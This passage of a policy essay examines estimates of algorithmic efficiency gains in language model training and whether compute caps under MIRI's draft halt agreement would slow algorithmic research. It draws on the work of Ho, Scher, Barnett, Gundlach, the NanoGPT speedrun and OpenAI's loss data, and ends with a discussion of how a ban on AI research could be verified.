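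A model published later therefore has a lower predicted loss for the same P and D. Training compute is about 6 × P × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred one that was good at predicting models left out of the fit. In that version effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, so the compute needed for a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year. This is the source of the threefold figure in MIRI's draft. The first version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A later version widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

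The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from better fine-tuning, reasoning and everything else developers do to a model afterwards. The period it covers ends just before those methods became central to the field.

### Models from 2023 to 2025

A month after MIRI published its draft agreement, the draft's first author, Aaron Scher, reported a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell.

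The median across the levels was 16-fold a year. Scher's own weights, which favoured levels with more data, gave an average of almost 60-fold. After also considering other research, he expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and uses so many tokens that it costs more to run, so part of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead.

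Some of Scher's results are hard to believe. The compute requirement fell about twofold a year at an index score of 50, but 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45. The first model in his data to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week.

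Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Many people believe that the developers of these two models used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with less compute without inventing anything. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two data points.

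Shah also wanted separate figures for catching up with inefficient models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The distinction matters for a halt because violators would most want to match the best existing models. Scher's data can't reliably separate the two cases, since the leading companies often keep their training compute secret. OpenAI's o1, for example, is missing from the analysis for that reason.

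More broadly, Shah argued that a method can't be trusted when its results range from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold depending on the capability level. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but pointed out that even the low end of his results was generally above the threefold rate he had believed before. He thought he should have known that threefold was too low, because that estimate came from pretraining alone.

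Shah gave several reasons why Scher's figures might still be too high. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also get some of their ability from inference. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks but thought inference costs mattered little for catastrophic risks, citing a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that inference costs are significant for the hardest tasks models can now do, which matter most commercially.

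Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts of how much training compute it would take, by late September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier that had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's central guess was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah distrusted the method but still expected a fall of almost 13-fold, to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, though he added that he expected this kind of test to exaggerate true catch-up progress.

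Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published that same month, describes an even larger gap between methods. Magic, a small AI company, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. A base model has been through pretraining only, so reasoning and benchmark tuning can't explain the result. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3's, and cost around half a million dollars. Magic had been improving its methods for some time, so the factor of 50 isn't a yearly rate, but the run was well under MIRI's Strict Threshold.

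### Doubts about the statistics

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, later reviewed the literature in the Epoch AI post that gives a best guess of tenfold a year. He doesn't trust any single number in it. Including error bars, the pretraining estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers have few models they can compare over a long period, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

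One of the most serious criticisms of Ho's work is that one of his papers assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate, pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction. For instance, if the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula will attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. The true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of Ho's estimate. If the estimate is that efficiency triples each year, a ninth of that rate on a logarithmic scale is growth of only 13 percent a year.

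Direct comparisons make such a low rate unlikely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates a rate of two- to fivefold a year from this and similar models. Estimates based on quite different methods also tend to be several-fold a year.

| Estimate | Data | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
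| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 1.6× to 1.7×, depending on when AlexNet's training stops |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×; overall expectation 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Review of earlier estimates, with post-training added | 10× | 2× to 50× |

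Ho's best guess is higher than most pretraining estimates because he tried to allow for post-training. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

### Better data and distillation

If training became ten times more efficient every year, it should have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doesn't see how the differences in their design could account for a gain that large. He thinks the explanation is partly that some innovations help more at larger scales, and partly that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

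Developers used to train models on loosely filtered web pages. They now select text far more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use strong models to write training material for weaker ones. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving.

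Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public data set, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

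This is well below the other recent estimates, but the experiment leaves out post-training, synthetic data and anything the leading labs keep secret. The split between data and models might also differ in large runs. Patel and Han suspect that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text. Many changes to model design are valuable because they make very large runs possible, and a test at 10^19 FLOP can't show that benefit.

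Steven Byrnes expects a breakthrough from small experiments but is more sceptical about efficiency gains in ordinary language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that the core learning algorithm has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the correction of a widespread mistake in how developers balanced model size against data. That is about 30 percent a year. Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, but his breakdown helps show which gains matter for a limit written in FLOP.

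Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat now does better on a combined benchmark score for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that this might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they would account for a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year.

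Byrnes thinks a similar confusion inflates companies' figures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more of the time, and then fixes the problem. Its engineers might call the fix an algorithmic gain, but the training run still needs as many FLOP as before. Such a gain doesn't weaken a training limit, though it lets a hidden cluster finish sooner.

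Better data weakens the limit just as much as a better algorithm does, but distillation has a more limited effect. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't give anyone greater abilities for the same 10^25 FLOP. A commenter on Scher's analysis saw this as a reason for governments to worry less, since each low-compute model might depend on someone having first trained a high-compute one. That is much less reassuring under a halt, because the high-compute models already exist and MIRI's draft would let people keep running them.

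### OpenAI's loss data

None of these estimates covers the leading labs' progress in 2026. Some evidence on that came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are for loss, also called log-perplexity, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's major results in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76.

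*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Some of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the figures may not account for this. Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. This effect is probably minor, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 downloadable models on code, web text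 and other material and got much the same result each time.

Even if the acceleration is real, algorithms may not be improving seven times as fast. A lower loss can come from a larger run, better methods or both. If a new model has 30 times the effective compute of an old one, better methods contributed a factor of three if the run was ten times larger, but a factor of ten if it was only three times larger. OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

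The earlier trend was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In a reply to METR, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI then had spare chips and could train one or more larger models within months. gw isn't certain of this account but thinks an alternative would have to explain events better.

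If gw is right, it makes more sense to average the slow and fast periods. Based on METR's two lines, loss fell by just under 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. Part of that fall came from larger runs. The loss data are therefore good evidence that pretraining has not run out of improvements, but they don't justify multiplying any of the efficiency estimates by seven.

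Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall. Some of that rise came from spending more compute on reinforcement learning, so it wasn't all due to efficiency gains.

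This limits what a cap on loss could achieve. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit wouldn't permit stronger base models each time pretraining became more efficient. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a loss limit needs other measures alongside it. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if his results also apply to the leading labs. Developers might also find ways to raise a model's loss without making it weaker.

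### Which rate a halt should use

Governments need a catch-up rate to work out when people could reproduce today's best models under a fixed compute limit. The rate should include gains from better data, distillation and post-training, because violators can use all of them. Tenfold a year is a sensible central figure. It is Ho's best guess, close to Shah's prediction for 2026, and half of what Scher expected. The low results from Byrnes and from Patel and Han don't contradict it, since they leave out much of what reduces the compute needed to catch up.

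A ban, however, is meant to prevent a capability that no model has yet reached, so developers cannot distil it from an existing model or copy a known method for producing it. They would have to rely on frontier progress, which is probably slower.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that labs measure frontier progress by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model's performance, then dividing that by the compute the new model used. In his invented example, matching a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so the gain is about threefold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside the labs come from calculations like this.

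Under a halt, developers can't move to larger runs each year, so Davidson's alternative calculation fits their situation better. It estimates how much compute the old methods would need to match a model trained with the new methods at last year's scale. In the example, the gain falls to 2.5-fold. He expects the real difference to be small too, but his numbers are illustrative, and he calls on AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

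For this kind of progress, threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate. Patel and Han's figures and Byrnes's imply somewhat lower rates, but they leave out most post-training. Amodei's guess is a little higher. Tenfold is plausible enough that a halt should be able to work even at that rate. The rate could also rise before a halt begins. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and Patel and Han note that automated researchers could be well suited to improving training data because they can test what works.

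A developer held to 10^24 FLOP could learn from existing frontier models, which used more than a hundred times as much compute, and close that gap at the catch-up rate. Beyond those models, its progress would slow to the frontier rate. How long this second stage lasts depends on how far today's models are from a dangerous one, which cannot be determined by measuring efficiency.

MIRI's draft uses a threefold annual rate for both purposes. That is defensible for new capabilities but probably too low for setting how fast the limit on unmonitored chips must shrink, because the owners of those chips could learn from existing models. At the 20-fold rate Scher himself expected, the limit would fall from sixteen H100s to one in eleven months, compared with two and a half years at threefold.

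## Whether a compute cap also slows algorithmic progress

All the rates in the previous section come from a period when AI companies were buying more chips every year. Training runs grew, and researchers had more compute for experiments. A halt would end that growth in compute. If better algorithms depend on that growth, a compute limit would weaken more slowly than the historical rates suggest, and MIRI would have less reason to restrict research in addition to compute.

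A cap could leave researchers with fewer or smaller experiments to learn from. It could also keep them from getting the full benefit of methods that work best in large runs. Much depends on what the law caps. MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP applies to each training run, so a company that keeps its chips has enough compute for many runs below it. A limit on total research compute would be much tighter.

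### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett worked out how much compute people had used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. He chose improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models on which these two build. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

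Many of the compute totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at half its peak speed could repeat them in less than a day.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 improvements if nobody had been allowed more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (roughly 10^21 FLOP). A cap of eight H100s gives much the same result. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 10^21 FLOP in about a day and a half.

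Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. These typically reorganise a calculation so that chips finish it sooner. The answer is mathematically identical, so nobody has to train a whole model to check it. Some still need a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many chips, took the equivalent of about fifty H100s. This group matters less for a limit written in FLOP than its size suggests, because it mostly saves time or memory rather than FLOP.

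The other improvements have been getting more expensive because the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical improvement will take about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

That projection may reflect how many chips researchers have more than how many they need. In the same data, researchers with more hardware used more FLOP. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also suspects that scarcity would push them towards methods that suit low-compute AI, which are the methods a halt most needs to prevent.

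In other respects, the study underestimates the compute used in research. It leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale. It also omits post-training and all unpublished work at closed labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

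A bigger problem is that the study counts every improvement equally. Half of the improvements could have produced nearly all of the efficiency gain or hardly any of it.

### Improvements that need scale

To find out which improvements mattered most, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular changes and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would give a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

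The switch from the LSTM to the transformer behaved differently, because its benefit grew with the size of the run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at around 10^15 FLOP and 29 times less at around 3 × 10^16. (These figures come from a 2026 revision. The 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages that Epoch AI reported seem to come from an earlier version.)

The reason is that loss falls at different rates in the two designs. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each one with a curve of the form

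L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between them therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the size of the run multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

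Another scale-dependent innovation was correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the correction makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but improves efficiency tenfold or more at the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at that scale. The transformer and the correction together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

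This is a very long extrapolation. Their largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so they extended the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The earlier version extrapolated even further, to the compute frontier of 2025, according to its authors' summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The measured growth in the transformer's advantage is much firmer evidence than any of these totals.

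### What this means below 10^24 FLOP

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent yearly algorithmic progress came from using the 2017 transformer in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop that part. Forethought compares the total gain of 21,400-fold in the earlier version of the Gundlach paper with the 155-fold gain developers would have made if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads the smaller gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets 1.9-fold a year, while Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.6-fold. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the transformer.

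Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, which reduces the need to ban research. The direction of this argument is right, but 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The whole extrapolation to 2023 stays below that threshold, so developers training at MIRI's limit would keep all of those gains. They would lose only the further growth in gains that comes with larger runs, and they could still discover new methods that show most of their benefit at 10^24 FLOP.

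It is disputed whether they could make such discoveries without large experiments. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In his team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that advances that depend on compute gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value was hard to see.

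The transformer does not fit this argument well. Its advantage grows with scale, but its inventors needed only eight GPUs, and Gundlach and colleagues could detect an eightfold advantage in tiny runs. The corrected rule for balancing model size and data supports Josephson better. Developers had been following a rule derived partly from models that were too small, and the mistake wasted much compute only in larger runs. So a cap on run size would probably hide some improvements completely, but it would not reliably hide the most important ones.

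Josephson also discusses DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's engineers made up for scarce hardware with better methods, most of which work best at scale. This shows that a lab short of chips can innovate, but DeepSeek trained at about three times MIRI's Strict Threshold.

Some algorithmic improvements help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved performance at low compute but hurt it once compute was high enough. A cap does not reduce gains of this kind, which are most useful to someone with a small hidden cluster.

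A cap's effect on post-training is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it works poorly on weak models, and Forethought thinks the benefits probably grow with scale. If so, a cap would limit how much developers could improve new models this way. It would do less to limit improvements to powerful models that people have already downloaded, because those are large enough for the methods to work.

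Scale dependence is a problem for Plan A, which adds chips while trying to hold algorithms back. Under *AI 2040*, training runs would grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought argues that such growth makes new methods harder to miss. In its example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale. Regulators would therefore find it harder each year to keep researchers from noticing improvements.

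A related problem with a long halt is that someone could discover a method under the cap whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did. If a country then broke the agreement and trained at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, that advantage would become about six times larger.

### Whether researchers can do without compute

Economists have approached the question by treating AI research as a kind of production, with compute and researchers as its inputs. Most of them want to know whether a huge number of AI researchers could set off an "intelligence explosion" without any new chips. Their standard formula also shows what might happen if the researchers stayed and compute became scarce:

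F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is the work of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. How easily one input can replace the other depends on ρ, which economists usually convert into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, compute is a bottleneck, and adding researchers cannot raise F above a ceiling.

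The table applies this formula to a hundredfold cut in research compute, with the same researchers and equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort left after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Labour and capital in US manufacturing | 4% |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's likely range | 6% |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's likely range | 10% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's main estimate for AI labs | 35% |

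Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an Epoch AI post that used the manufacturing figure. Forethought considers that figure too low for AI research because economists measured it where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and because factories have no equivalent of trying an idea on a smaller model first. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

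These objections matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because the formula implies a ceiling on progress when the value is 0.7 but not when it is 1. They matter much less for a halt, because a hundredfold cut in compute removes at least nine-tenths of the research effort at any value in that range.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate in the table that uses data on AI companies. They measured how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their research towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute got cheaper relative to salaries. The shift was large, which implies that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other (σ = 2.58).

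They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The number of these a lab can afford is proportional to

K_res / K_tra

where K_res is its research compute and K_tra is the compute it uses for training. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

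So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

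In the second model, a cap on run size alone could remove the bottleneck. If governments cut the largest legal run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and labs keep their research chips, K_tra falls a hundredfold and each lab can run a hundred times as many experiments at the new maximum size. MIRI's whitelist would prevent this in declared runs, but the whitelist is a restriction on research, separate from the compute cap.

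There is also some historical reason to doubt that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago, yet progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If he is right, the 16-chip limit would slow illicit research more than the cap on training runs would, because anyone running experiments of that size would need a declared facility or a cluster large enough for inspectors to find.

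### What happens if compute stops growing

A freeze is milder than a hundredfold cut because labs keep the chips they have, though they get no more. Its effect can be estimated from figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). From late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. On those numbers, compute growth accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort.

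In their growth model, ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain steady progress. If compute froze while staff numbers kept growing as before, progress would eventually slow from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold. If hiring stopped too, progress would slow further, unless AI systems filled in for the missing staff. The 1.3-fold rate would be slow enough for Plan A's ten-year assumption, but Plan A lets compute grow.

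The AI Futures Project's forecasting model produces a similar result. With one set of parameters, AI can take over the coding work at an AI company in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. When all growth in training and experiment compute stops at the start of 2027 in the model, AI can't take over the coding work until 2039, and superintelligence takes more than five further years.

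Only part of this delay comes from slower algorithms. The model assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. Compute then accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. A rough reconstruction of the run suggests that, over the first twelve years, algorithms would improve about half as fast as they otherwise would. Losing larger training runs then doubles the delay again.

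The result depends heavily on the date of the freeze. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late. Labs have bought most of the chips they need by the time of the freeze, and they keep them. Progress from the automated coder to superintelligence still slows, taking about four years. The model is built largely on expert guesses, but a freeze would probably lose much of its value if governments waited until AI was close to automating research.

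Economists still have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute and training compute among the possible bottlenecks.

### A contest on eight chips

Since 2024, programmers have competed publicly in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest shows how much researchers can achieve with half the hardware that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants start from a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They may change almost anything except the data.

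The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). In June 2026, an AI research system set the latest record listed by Backlist (2026), a site that collects technical posts. Its run took 77.34 seconds, making it 35 times as fast as the first entry.

The speed of these gains is misleading because the first entry reproduced a 2019 model and left out many later improvements. METR found that contestants mostly imported or adapted ideas in the first 20 records. Over the whole contest up to March 2026, ideas taken directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3, and new inventions by a factor of only 1.6. If governments banned research elsewhere, small teams would have far fewer new ideas to import.

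In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach calculates that the contest represents a fall in training FLOP of about 1.6-fold a year, counting from 2019. This almost exactly matches his team's estimate for runs of 10^18 FLOP, though he calls the agreement suspiciously close. Over the four years that both estimates cover, they differ by more than a factor of two. The contest keeps the data fixed, and allowing for better data raises his figure to about 2.2-fold a year.

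If algorithmic efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, MIRI's sixteen-chip limit would take almost six years to shrink to one chip, compared with two and a half years at threefold. Six years is probably too optimistic, because sixteen H100s can carry out far larger runs than those in the contest, and their owners could also use better data and post-training.

Some discoveries from the contest have worked at much larger scales. Contestants invented Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which METR describes as frontier-scale models. When Jordan applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the full GPT-2 on a standard test for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with a roughly 3.5-fold training speedup for the small model. Willison quotes Karpathy as crediting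 the contest with many of the improvements in nanochat.

Jordan doubts that every trick will scale, and the record times leave out a great deal of trial and error. AI agents that Prime Intellect set to work on the speedrun made about 10,000 runs. They were good at tuning and combining methods but relied on human records for new ideas. Even that many runs, if each were as short as the June record, would take sixteen H100s only four or five days, so a cap that leaves sixteen chips unmonitored would not stop this kind of research.

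### An experiment that would narrow the dispute

Ho and Whitfill want to replace arguments over old data with experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Other experiments would test whether methods developed in small runs still work in large ones. If researchers with little compute did nearly as well as those with more, and their methods still worked in large runs, a cap would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

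A version designed for a halt might give similar teams one, sixteen or several hundred H100s for a year, all starting from the same public methods. Every failed run would count towards the team's budget, which would fix the main gap in Barnett's study. The organisers would then test each team's best method at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, holding the data fixed in one set of tests and leaving it open in another. They could also give some teams equal total compute but different limits on each run, to find out whether a cap on run size slows research by itself.

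Ho and Whitfill warn that only a few companies can afford to test methods at frontier scale. That is a serious obstacle to studying an intelligence explosion, but researchers working under a halt would need to test methods only up to its compute limit, which would cost far less. The small teams would also be cheap to equip. At the 2024 rental price that Gundlach gives, eight H100s cost about $20,000 a month.

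A year-long trial could measure how quickly teams find ordinary improvements, but it would reveal much less about rare inventions like the transformer. Even a hundred teams might find none in a year, while a halt lasting decades would give people far more time to find one.

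## Whether AI research can be restricted and the restriction checked

Small teams can find better training methods with a handful of chips, so limiting compute alone won't stop algorithmic research. MIRI's draft agreement also bans much of that research. Governments would then have to check that their rivals were obeying the ban, which would be difficult because research leaves far fewer traces than a data centre.

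*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how compliance with limits on AI research might be checked. Scher uses as his example the MIRI draft, on which he was first author, and leaves open exactly which research it should ban. He is uncertain how easy verification would be.

### The people a ban would have to reach

MIRI thinks a ban could work partly because few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Because some companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, publish too little to be counted, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. The head of an Amazon research lab said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount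 of compute.

Other definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A secret project to build a frontier model would probably need some of the 5,000, but an entirely new approach to AI could come from someone who isn't on any list of AI researchers.

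Under Article IX of the draft, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working close to the restricted subjects. The agency would explain the rules, punish violations and run a secure channel for people who accidentally make a banned discovery. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues also think incentives could help, citing the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work.

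Scher expects that making the research a crime would cut effort on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

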